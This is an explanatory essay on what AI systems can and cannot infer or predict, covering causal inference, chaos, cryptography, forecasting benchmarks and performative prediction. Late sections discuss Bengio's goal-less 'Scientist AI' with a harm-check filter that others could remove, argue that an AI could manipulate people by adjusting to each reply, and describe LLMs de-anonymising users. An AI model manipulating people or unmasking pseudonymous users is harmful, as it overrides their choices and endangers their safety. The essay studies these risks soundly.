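The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how quickly AI performance on unfamiliar tasks can improve. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, reported in its April revision that the highest score by an AI model was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

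*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which the foundation published on 3 September, gives two scores for the model. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, returns its actions and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The standard-harness score is the one to compare with the earlier scores, and on that basis the best result rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in about six months.

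By September, such models could learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, although the March scores might have suggested otherwise. We cannot tell from the scores why this changed. Later models may be better at working out new rules, or their developers may have trained them on similar games, which would make the test less unfamiliar. A failure may also have little to do with inference. The two September scores came from the same model, but they differed by more than a third of the possible score because of how the surrounding software handled its memory.

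The improvement varies across unfamiliar settings, since Astra still missed the altered law in most of its runs in LongChang's simulated rooms.

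## What can no degree of intelligence infer from the data it has?

A better experimenter than GPT-6 Astra could find the altered laws in LongChang's rooms by running the right tests. Other questions stay open however capable the reasoner is. Their answers may depend on an experiment nobody has run, a measurement finer than any instrument can make, or events nobody recorded. They may also follow from the data only through a calculation too long for any computer.

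### Seeing and doing

Suppose an engineer watches two lights, X and Y, on a machine she can't open. Each light is on half the time, and the two match 90 per cent of the time. The machine might switch X at random and have Y copy it, with an error one time in ten. It might instead switch Y at random and have X copy it, with the same error rate. Or a hidden switch might drive both lights, with each copying it independently and making an error about 5.3 per cent of the time. Each combination of lights appears as often in one of these machines as in the others, so she can't tell which she has by watching. But if she overrode the wiring and held X on, Y would be on 90 per cent of the time in the first machine and half the time in the other two.

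| How the machine works | Y is on when she sees X on | Y is on when she holds X on |
|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | 90% | 90% |
| Y drives X | 90% | 50% |
| A hidden switch drives both | 90% | 50% |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the middle column as P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and the last one as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where 1 means "on". Every glance at the lights is equally probable under all three machines, so it provides zero bits of evidence for one over another, and so do a million glances. (If one light visibly lagged behind the other, the delay would be a clue, though a hidden switch could cause a delay too.)

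The engineer's observations partly determine how often Y would be on if she held X on. Both lights were on in 45 per cent of the observations, and X was on while Y was off in another 5 per cent. Holding X on would have changed nothing in these cases. In the remaining half X was off, and the engineer doesn't know whether Y would have been on if she had held X on. Y might have been on in all of those cases or in none. The probability that Y is on when she holds X on is therefore between 0.45 and 0.95, and no analysis of the same observations can narrow that range without a further assumption.

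The engineer can quickly test whether X drives Y by holding X on and watching Y. If X does drive Y, each trial provides on average 0.53 bits of evidence against the other two machines. Nineteen trials provide about ten bits, which multiply the odds that X drives Y by about 1,000. If X does not drive Y, she cannot tell from these trials whether Y drives X or a hidden switch drives both. She would have to hold Y on and watch X to find out.

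*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that her difficulty is the normal case. The paper describes a system by a structural causal model, which has a mechanism for each observed variable and a probability distribution for outside influences. Each mechanism determines its variable's value from other variables and the outside influences. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. We can use such a model to answer questions at three levels: what we will see, what will happen if we act, and what would have happened if we had acted differently.

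Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every such model, complete knowledge of one level leaves questions open at the levels above it. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing, there are no exceptions. Whatever the true model, another one produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention, a result that also appears in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). The theorem assumes the reasoner already knows the exact probabilities, as if from endless data, so neither more data of the same kind nor more computing time would help.

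Observational data can favour a treatment even when giving it to everyone would lower survival. In a medical example from the same work, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who do not. But if everyone took it, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The doctors are good at choosing the patients whom the drug will help, so the treated patients differed from the others to begin with.

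Even a perfect clinical trial may not show how a treatment affected a particular patient. Suppose doctors assign a treatment by tossing a coin, and half the patients in each group survive. The treatment might make no difference to anyone, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who received the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. A trial of any size gives the same results in both cases, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. A researcher could learn more by finding a trait that separates the two halves, such as a gene, and running the trial on each half separately.

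### What experiments and assumptions add

Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem shows that a reasoner must add something to observations to learn causes from them, but they do not present it as a ban on such learning. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, also say that their field needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations.

Suppose the engineer can now see the switch. She also knows that Y does not drive X, and that nothing except the switch influences both lights. She can then work out what holding X on would do without touching the machine, by a method called backdoor adjustment:

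P(Y | do(X)) = sum over z of P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

Here z is the position of the switch. When X and the switch are both on, Y is on 94.7 per cent of the time. When X is on by mistake and the switch is off, Y is on 5.3 per cent of the time. The switch is on half the time, so the formula averages the two figures and gives 50 per cent, which is correct. The plain comparison gave 90 per cent because the switch is usually on when X is on. If some other unseen part also drove both lights, the formula would give a wrong figure, and nothing in the result would show that it was wrong.

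Other methods need other assumptions, and *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) compares several of them. An instrumental variable is something that changes X and can affect Y only through X. A lottery for places on a training course might be one, if winning affects earnings only by getting people onto the course. Invariant risk minimisation compares data from several settings, such as hospitals, and looks for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. It assumes that the causal mechanism is the same in every setting and that the settings differ enough to reveal which features are merely correlated with the outcome.

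Recording more variables doesn't always reveal the direction of causation. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y with a chain that runs the other way. If the first variable in each chain is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each later variable copies the one before it with an error one time in ten, the two chains produce the same distribution of observations. Yet setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with a probability of 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the backward one. Some other arrangements can be distinguished from these chains by observation. If X and Y both affect Z but not each other, then X and Y are unrelated overall but related among cases with the same Z, a pattern neither chain produces. An analyst can often recover part of a causal diagram from such patterns, provided she assumes that no variables look unrelated merely because two effects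 cancel.

All these assumptions work by excluding causal models that would otherwise fit the data. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, researchers justify some of them by expert knowledge, and others by arguing that they exclude only a negligible part of all possible models. Intelligence can help here, because a very capable reasoner might know more about which assumptions hold, or notice in old records a lottery or rule change that worked as an unplanned experiment.

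Fokoué draws a much stronger conclusion, that systems trained only on observational data, including virtually all language models, are provably confined to questions about seeing. The theorem does not show this. It limits what anyone could learn from the hospital's records alone, but text also contains many reports of experiments. A model that has read that the treated group in a randomised trial recovered faster has information about what the treatment does, even though the model never treated anyone. Language models that work as agents also intervene, as Astra did when it pushed balls about in LongChang.

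The choice between rival theories can remain unresolved for a long time when nobody can run the experiment that would distinguish them. A theoretical physicist writing for Science 2.0 gives the example of quantum gravity, the search for a theory that reconciles gravity with quantum mechanics. String theory and loop quantum gravity are both candidates, and no experimental evidence favors either. An AI system might propose a better theory, check it against existing measurements, or even run laboratory equipment, but somebody would still have to build the equipment. The physicist is suspicious of any theory whose only distinctive prediction could be tested only with a particle accelerator as big around as the Earth's orbit. He allows that someone may find an indirect test, since astronomical sources already let physicists study energies that no accelerator can reach. Intelligence could help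 find a more practical test of this kind, and a system that calculates the expected information gain of its experiments would look for one.

### A curve without its equation

Physicists often have to infer a law from what it has produced. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) included one such task among 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day. When it could search the web, GPT-6 Astra solved the other 49, at an average cost of under three dollars each, but failed this one. The task shows a graph and asks for a differential equation that has the curve as its solution. The equation must be autonomous, meaning that time does not appear in it explicitly. It can have at most five terms and no derivative beyond the first, and its coefficients must be round numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. The four other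 agents in the test also failed this task.

Calculating a curve from an equation is usually routine, but in the other direction one curve can fit many equations. A quantity that decays as y = e^(−t) satisfies all of these, where y′ is its rate of change:

y′ = −y,  (y′)² = y²,  (y′)² = −y × y′

Under the equation with two squares, the quantity could also grow, and under the last equation it could also stay constant. A graph of the decay alone cannot show which equation the system follows. To tell, someone would have to start the system from another state, or disturb it, and watch what happens.

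This ambiguity probably does not explain Astra's failure. The problem asked for any equation that matches the curve, so several right answers should have made it easier. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues point out that whoever set the problem knew the equation, while the agents had only a picture, and that the solution involves some play on the terms of the question. They kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to bend the rules to find what produced slightly imprecise data. Each agent had one attempt at the only problem of this kind, so the failure is weak evidence of a limit on what such systems can infer.

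The same test illustrates how easily people and machines misjudge what is possible. Without web access, Astra rejected as impossible two problems that it solved with access. The researchers at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

### Chaos

Even a reasoner that knows the exact law may be unable to forecast, because its measurements are never exact. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop any whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step deletes the first digit after the point. Suppose someone measures the starting value to 20 binary digits, or about one part in a million. After 20 steps those digits are gone, and the values from then on depend only on digits that nobody measured. A measurement a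 million times finer adds 20 more digits, and so 20 more steps.

A system is chaotic when small errors in it grow exponentially, as they do here. If an error grows in proportion to e^(λt), where the growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, it reaches the largest size that a forecaster can tolerate after

time = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(1,000,000), or about 14, Lyapunov times, and a billion times more precisely extends it by about 21. In the doubling example, λ is ln 2 per step, so 14 Lyapunov times come to the same 20 steps.

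Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, use this arithmetic to argue that intelligence has a ceiling in some domains. They are answering Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every particle. The superintelligence they consider has unlimited memory and computing power but has to obey the laws of physics. It cannot know the positions exactly because instruments have finite precision, outside forces disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add uncertainty. Better equipment can reduce some of these errors but can't remove them all.

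They add that uncertainty on the scale of atoms can make visible motion unpredictable surprisingly soon. Quantum mechanics leaves the position of a 170-gram billiard ball uncertain by at least about 2.5 × 10^(−17) metres after one second, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. Suppose each ball has a radius of 3 centimetres and rolls a metre between collisions, on a table without friction. A small error in where one ball hits the next changes the second ball's direction, and over a metre the error becomes about 17 times larger. After 12 or 13 collisions the error is as large as a ball, and nobody could have predicted whether the next collision would happen.

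The weather is the best-known chaotic system. FourCastNet failed on strong cyclones because its training data lacked them, but chaos limits even a model trained on every kind of storm. Heninger and Johnson put the useful range of weather simulations at about 10 days, after which the historical average for the place and season is a better guess. Others put the limit nearer two weeks. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements might extend forecasts even less than the formula above suggests, because errors grow faster in small eddies than in large weather systems. In one standard model of turbulence, each halving of an eddy's size multiplies the time its errors take to spread to the next size up by 0.63. If the largest step takes one unit of time, all the steps together take 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …, which totals about 2.7. If that largest step takes five days,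 no measurement, however fine, would extend the forecast beyond about two weeks.

Experiments with AI weather models have reopened the question of how far ahead the weather can be forecast. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, and searched for the starting conditions that would have produced its best forecasts of the weather in 2020. With these conditions, its errors at 10 days were 86 per cent smaller on average, and its forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days. They concluded that accurate starting conditions would allow skilful forecasts well beyond two weeks. But they found those conditions by using the weather that followed, which no forecaster has. When they gave the same conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21 per cent, so part of the adjustment had corrected for GraphCast's own faults rather than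 for errors in the measurements.

There is also reason to doubt that AI weather models reproduce the atmosphere's chaos. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that very small errors grow much more slowly in the AI model Pangu-Weather than in physics-based models. Taken at face value, this would imply that the atmosphere has no limit of predictability. With errors as large as those in today's measurements, Pangu-Weather behaved much more like the physics-based models. An AI model can therefore forecast well even if it is a poor tool for finding out how far ahead anyone could forecast.

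Many useful predictions are still possible in chaotic systems. Nobody can predict the hundredth value in the doubling example from a measurement of the first, but over a long run, the sequence from almost any starting value is below 0.5 half the time. Climate forecasts likewise predict averages over many paths rather than any single path. Heninger and Johnson accept this and expect a superintelligence to find statistical patterns that people have missed. They also describe systems where even statistical prediction would fail, either because the statistics change unpredictably or because the system can settle into several different patterns depending on how it starts.

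Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much that affects what a person does.

Even if it does, steering takes much less foresight than forecasting. In the doubling example, 1/3 leads to 2/3 and 2/3 back to 1/3. A value that starts a thousandth away from 1/3 leaves this cycle within about nine steps. But someone who can measure each value to within a thousandth and push it by a few thousandths can keep it near the cycle indefinitely. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general method of this kind in 1990. A manipulator likewise would not need to foresee a whole conversation if it could adjust to each reply, so chaos is a better protection against plans that have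 to work without correction along the way.

### When the answer takes too long to compute

Encryption software uses generators that turn a short secret number, the seed, into a long stream of bits that looks random. A stream from a 256-bit seed can be described briefly by the seed and the generator's program, which is perhaps a few thousand bits long. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner, once it knew the program, would guess the next bit wrong at most 256 times, because each mistake would rule out at least half of the remaining seeds. A reasoner using real computers would keep guessing wrong half the time.

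There are about 1.2 × 10^77 possible seeds. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to try them all. The search would also take too much energy. Erasing one bit of computer memory at 3 degrees above absolute zero takes at least 2.9 × 10^(−23) joules. Even if trying a seed erased only one bit, trying them all would take as much energy as 27 billion stars like the Sun emit in ten billion years. Computers that erase nothing could in theory use less energy, but they would still need as much time. A quantum computer using Grover's algorithm could search the seeds in about 3.4 × 10^38 steps, which would still take about 10^22 years at a billion steps a second.

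These figures apply to trial and error, and nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. A proof that secure generators exist would also settle a major open question in mathematics, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Most experts think the answer is no, and that good generators are secure. The limit is therefore less certain than the engineer's inability to learn from watching her two lights, because the stream contains the information and a sufficiently clever method might extract it. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues mention that AI agents have recently solved important open problems in mathematics. Such a system might find a flaw that people have overlooked in a particular generator.

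Attackers have usually succeeded by learning something about the seed. In 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found that the Netscape web browser made its seeds from the time of day and the identification numbers of two running programs. Someone who knew roughly when a connection began had so few seeds to try that they could find the right one within a minute, even though the encryption itself was no weaker.

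### What nobody wrote down

A survey or database holds only what somebody chose to record, and the outcome may depend on something else. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much this matters for predicting people's lives. It used a study that had followed thousands of American families, most with unmarried parents, from the birth of a child around 2000. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues gave 160 teams of researchers almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training. The teams had to predict the same outcomes for other families.

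Salganik and his colleagues published the results in 2020. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The winning methods were only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs: the mother's education, marital status and race, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The size of a prediction's error depended much more on the family than on the method.

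A little algebra shows why better methods might not have helped. The error of any predictor has two parts:

total error = variation left open by the recorded facts + error from learning imperfectly

Suppose a child's grades depend equally on two unrelated factors, and a survey records only one of them. Nobody can predict grades from the survey with an R² above 0.5, because half of the variation is unrelated to anything in the data. Surveying more families or using better methods only reduces the error in estimating how the recorded factor relates to grades.

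In 2024 Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others published a follow-up based on long interviews with 40 of the families. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Some of what matters happens after the last survey, some is missing from the surveys, and some is recorded only roughly. They also allowed for error from learning, which may have been considerable in the challenge because the teams had about six times as many variables as families to learn from. Someone who already knew a great deal about how families live might therefore have scored higher with the same data. The best possible score may be some way above what the 160 teams achieved.

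In a much larger attempt, reported in 2023, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues trained a transformer on official Danish records of the health, education, income, work and addresses of millions of people, with events dated to the day. The model predicted early deaths and some personality features better than earlier methods did, which suggests that richer records help.

However, a model that beats earlier methods may still be unable to predict what will happen to a particular person. Suppose 1 per cent of a group will die within a few years, and a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of those who will die and 80 per cent of those who will not. Only about 4 per cent of the people it marks as likely to die will do so, because it also wrongly marks 20 per cent of the much larger number who survive. An insurer could still use the model to set prices for the whole group.

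Researchers can fill in missing information by collecting more data closer to the event. An interviewer who visited every month would learn of an illness or a quarrel with the landlord before it led to an eviction, but the visits would be expensive and many families would refuse them as an invasion of privacy. Six years before the event, the relevant information may not exist yet. For example, the employer who will lay off a child's mother may not have hired her.

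## What are such predictions used for, and what harm can they do when accurate?

Researchers could predict little about a particular family six years ahead, even from detailed records. Many other questions can be answered sooner, and people already pay for AI predictions about them. People can most easily judge how far to trust these predictions when someone regularly compares them with what happens. Checking a prediction about a world event means waiting for the date in question, while a laboratory can make and test a new molecule within weeks.

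### Forecasting world events

In the summer of 2026 the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines, asked whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. Suppose a forecaster gave this a probability of 80 per cent. A common way to grade such an answer is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster would score 0.04 if the outbreak reached five such people and 0.64 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out.

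The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report what they really believe. If an event has a true probability of q, a forecast of p scores on average

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. If q is 0.8, the expected squared error is 0.16 for a forecast of 80 per cent and 0.20 for a forecast of either 60 or 100 per cent.

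ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates the rest from databases of things such as share prices. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

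In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would often produce a gap at least as large as the one observed (p = 0.41). Scores for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also too close to the superforecasters' to show a difference in accuracy. On the market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before.

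The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered once. The institute adjusts for question difficulty to compare their forecasts with those of AI systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally discuss questions with each other and update their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. But its more serious objection is that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. A system could therefore score well by repeating the crowd's forecasts.

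Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, calculates that submitting the market price supplied with each question would score about 70.9 on ForecastBench's index. Epoch AI explains that 100 on this index is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no higher than the copied price. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both seem to have added information beyond the market price. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the market price and 51.5 without it.

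On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a stricter comparison, in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. That lead is far too small to distinguish from chance, and it is down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now seem to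 forecast about as well as the best people.

People making decisions often need to know what a choice would cause, which is harder to forecast than what will follow it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking whether the American economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. Voters may choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may stay bad afterwards, so the answer could be yes even if the victory did no harm. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if" questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Nobody has yet tested AI forecasts over decades.

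### Testing designed proteins in the laboratory

In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery published a laboratory test of Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies, which are proteins that attach to a specific target. Each design is a prediction that the protein will bind to its target. The company chose 52 targets that had no antibody in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures. The model produced up to 20 designs for each target, and the laboratory made them and measured whether they bound. About 16 per cent did, which the company described as more than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods.

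Most users of forecasts need more than 16 per cent accuracy, but a laboratory can work with that rate because it can discard the designs that fail. If every design had an independent 16 per cent chance of binding, 20 designs would include at least one success about 97 per cent of the time. But the laboratory found a binder for only half of the targets, so the model must have done much better on some targets than on others. Where it succeeded at all, perhaps a third of its designs bound. These figures come from the company that sells the model, and binding is only an early step towards a drug.

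### Calibration and abstention

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives an 80 per cent probability happen about 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who gave every Chai-2 design a 16 per cent chance of binding would have been well calibrated in that test without knowing which targets were hopeless.

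Engineers can correct a badly calibrated model if they have enough of its past forecasts. One method, Platt scaling, works with the log-odds of a forecast, ln(p/(1 − p)), and replaces them by

a × log-odds + b

where a and b are the numbers that would have worked best on past questions. With a = 0.63 and b = 0, a forecast of 90 per cent becomes 80 per cent. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* warns that one correction for all questions can weaken extreme forecasts that were already right, so it uses a separate b for each source of questions. A new kind of question has no past forecasts from which to calculate one.

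Training affects calibration too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares copies of one language model that differed only in the score used to reward them during training. The copy trained on the Brier score was best at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. But the best-calibrated copy was one trained on a logarithmic score, even though an ideal forecaster would give the same answers under either score.

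Greater capability can make some forecasts worse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the first 60 steps of simulated epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the trend. The models had to give a range of likely values for up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models were less accurate (a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy), though they were more accurate when growth before the fall was linear (+0.61). The more capable models had recognised the exponential growth and extended it further, which raised the top of their ranges far above what happened.

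The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because the trend broke, but they also tested 1,339 pre-vaccine measles seasons without selecting for a break. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead. Lack of knowledge does not fully explain this. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

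Yes-or-no questions can hide such errors. If the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, the Brier score is never worse than 1, whether the model predicted 2,000 cases or 2 billion. Scores that grade a forecast across the whole range of possible values keep getting worse as the error grows. AI systems' success on ForecastBench's yes-or-no questions is therefore weak evidence of how well they would forecast a runaway epidemic.

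A system can also abstain, or decline to answer, when it is not confident enough. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). With c = 9, the threshold is 90 per cent. Answers given with 95 per cent confidence then gain 0.5 points on average if they are right 95 per cent of the time. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time on unfamiliar cases, they lose 3 points on average, but the system still gives them because its confidence is above the threshold. FourCastNet had this problem when it forecast a moderate Hurricane Lee with no sign of doubt. Abstention therefore protects users only if the system can recognise unfamiliar cases.

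### An advanced AI that only predicts

Developers usually train advanced AI systems partly by rewarding outputs that people like or that accomplish a task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors worry that this can give a system goals nobody chose. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose "Scientist AI", a predictor without lasting goals. Its world model would generate theories to explain the observations and give each theory a probability. An inference machine would use those theories to answer questions, much as the ideal reasoner averages over programs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Scientist AI as intended to speed up safety-related research and act as a check on AI agents.

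*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a predictor called the Scientist AI. If a blogger claims that a bridge is unsafe, the training data would record that the blogger said so on a certain date, and the predictor would have to estimate the probability of a separate statement, "the bridge is unsafe". An ordinary language model learns to write what people would write, which may include imitating their aims, whereas the Scientist AI should treat those aims as facts that help to explain the text. Training would also never reward the predictor for anything that happens after someone uses its answers.

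Separate software would control which answers are released. It would use the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release, and withhold the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. For example, raising the odds of harm from 1:1,000 to 1:100 increases the log-odds by ln 10, or about 2.3.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous despite this check. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that very few possible predictors do this, which they support with argument but not measurement. They also argue that nothing in the training favours those few. They state what converting raw text into claims and facts must achieve, but do not give a finished procedure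 for it. Because the check relies on the predictor's own estimates, it can miss a danger if the training data contain little evidence about it.

The main objection is that a predictor without goals can still serve someone who has them. A person could ask it how likely each of a thousand plans is to make him rich, and carry out the best one. A short program could replace the person by feeding each result into the next round of questions. Together, the program and the predictor would pursue a goal. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that economic pressure to build such systems would be strong, because agents are more useful than tools that wait for someone to act on their advice.

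Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees do not prevent this, and they leave deliberate misuse out of their argument. They propose confining any pursuit of goals to code that people can inspect and having the predictor check each action for harm. This would help developers who want the check, but others could remove it.

People already use AI forecasts to bet and trade. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that the start-up FutureSearch bets on a prediction market when its AI's forecast differs from the market price, and that it had gained 6 per cent on $100,000 since June. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that customers of a third, Mantic, use its forecasts when they trade.

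### Private facts

Some predictions harm people because they are accurate. A person who criticises a government under a false name may be in danger if a system works out who she is, and hiding her name is not enough to prevent this because other details can identify her. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits of information. Knowing her home town provides about 16 bits if 100,000 people live there. Knowing her job provides about 10 more if one person in a thousand holds it, both in her town and elsewhere. Together, these two facts leave about 100 candidates.

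In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues found that GPT-4 could use people's Reddit comments to infer facts such as where they lived and how much they earned. Its first guess was correct up to 85 per cent of the time. In 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could link accounts that belonged to the same person. In the best case, the models found 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the links they reported were correct. The best earlier method found almost none of the matches at that level of precision.

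If 1,000 accounts all had a true match, these rates would produce about 680 correct links and 76 wrong ones. The wrong links could harm people who had nothing to do with the accounts. The share of wrong links would grow if many accounts had no match among the candidates, as would often happen outside a test. Good calibration increases the danger to people who are correctly linked, because someone who wants to expose them can act on only the reliable guesses.

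### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it will. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their money, and no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. A trusted forecast could have the same effect. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.

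"Performative Prediction" assumes that using a model θ changes the population, which then produces data from a distribution D(θ). For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it predicts the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model would. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. The owner of a stable model has no reason to retrain it, even if a different model would have led to a more predictable population or to fewer defaults.

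Let g(p) be the probability that an event happens after someone announces a forecast of p. The forecast is self-consistent if g(p) = p. If g has no sudden jumps, at least one self-consistent forecast exists, because g(0) cannot be below 0 and g(1) cannot be above 1, so the graph of g must meet the line y = p somewhere. Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made this kind of argument in 1954 against the claim that correct public predictions of social events are impossible.

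But there may be several self-consistent forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and a confident answer will bring in more money and effort. Without a forecast, the company has a 40 per cent chance of success. The table uses Heitzig's formula for how everyone reacts to a forecast.

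| Forecast | Chance of success after the announcement | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 31% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

Whether the announced forecast is 10, 80 or 90 per cent, that probability turns out to be correct. The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent also have the same average score, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the one that probably saves the company over the one that probably ruins it.

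A forecaster that keeps correcting its last answer will end up at one of these values without anyone choosing it. If it starts by announcing 40 per cent, the chance becomes 31 per cent. Announcing 31 lowers the chance to 23, announcing 23 lowers it to 17, and further corrections bring it towards 10. If the forecaster had started at 85 per cent, it would have moved towards 90.

### The Predict-O-Matic and the unread answer

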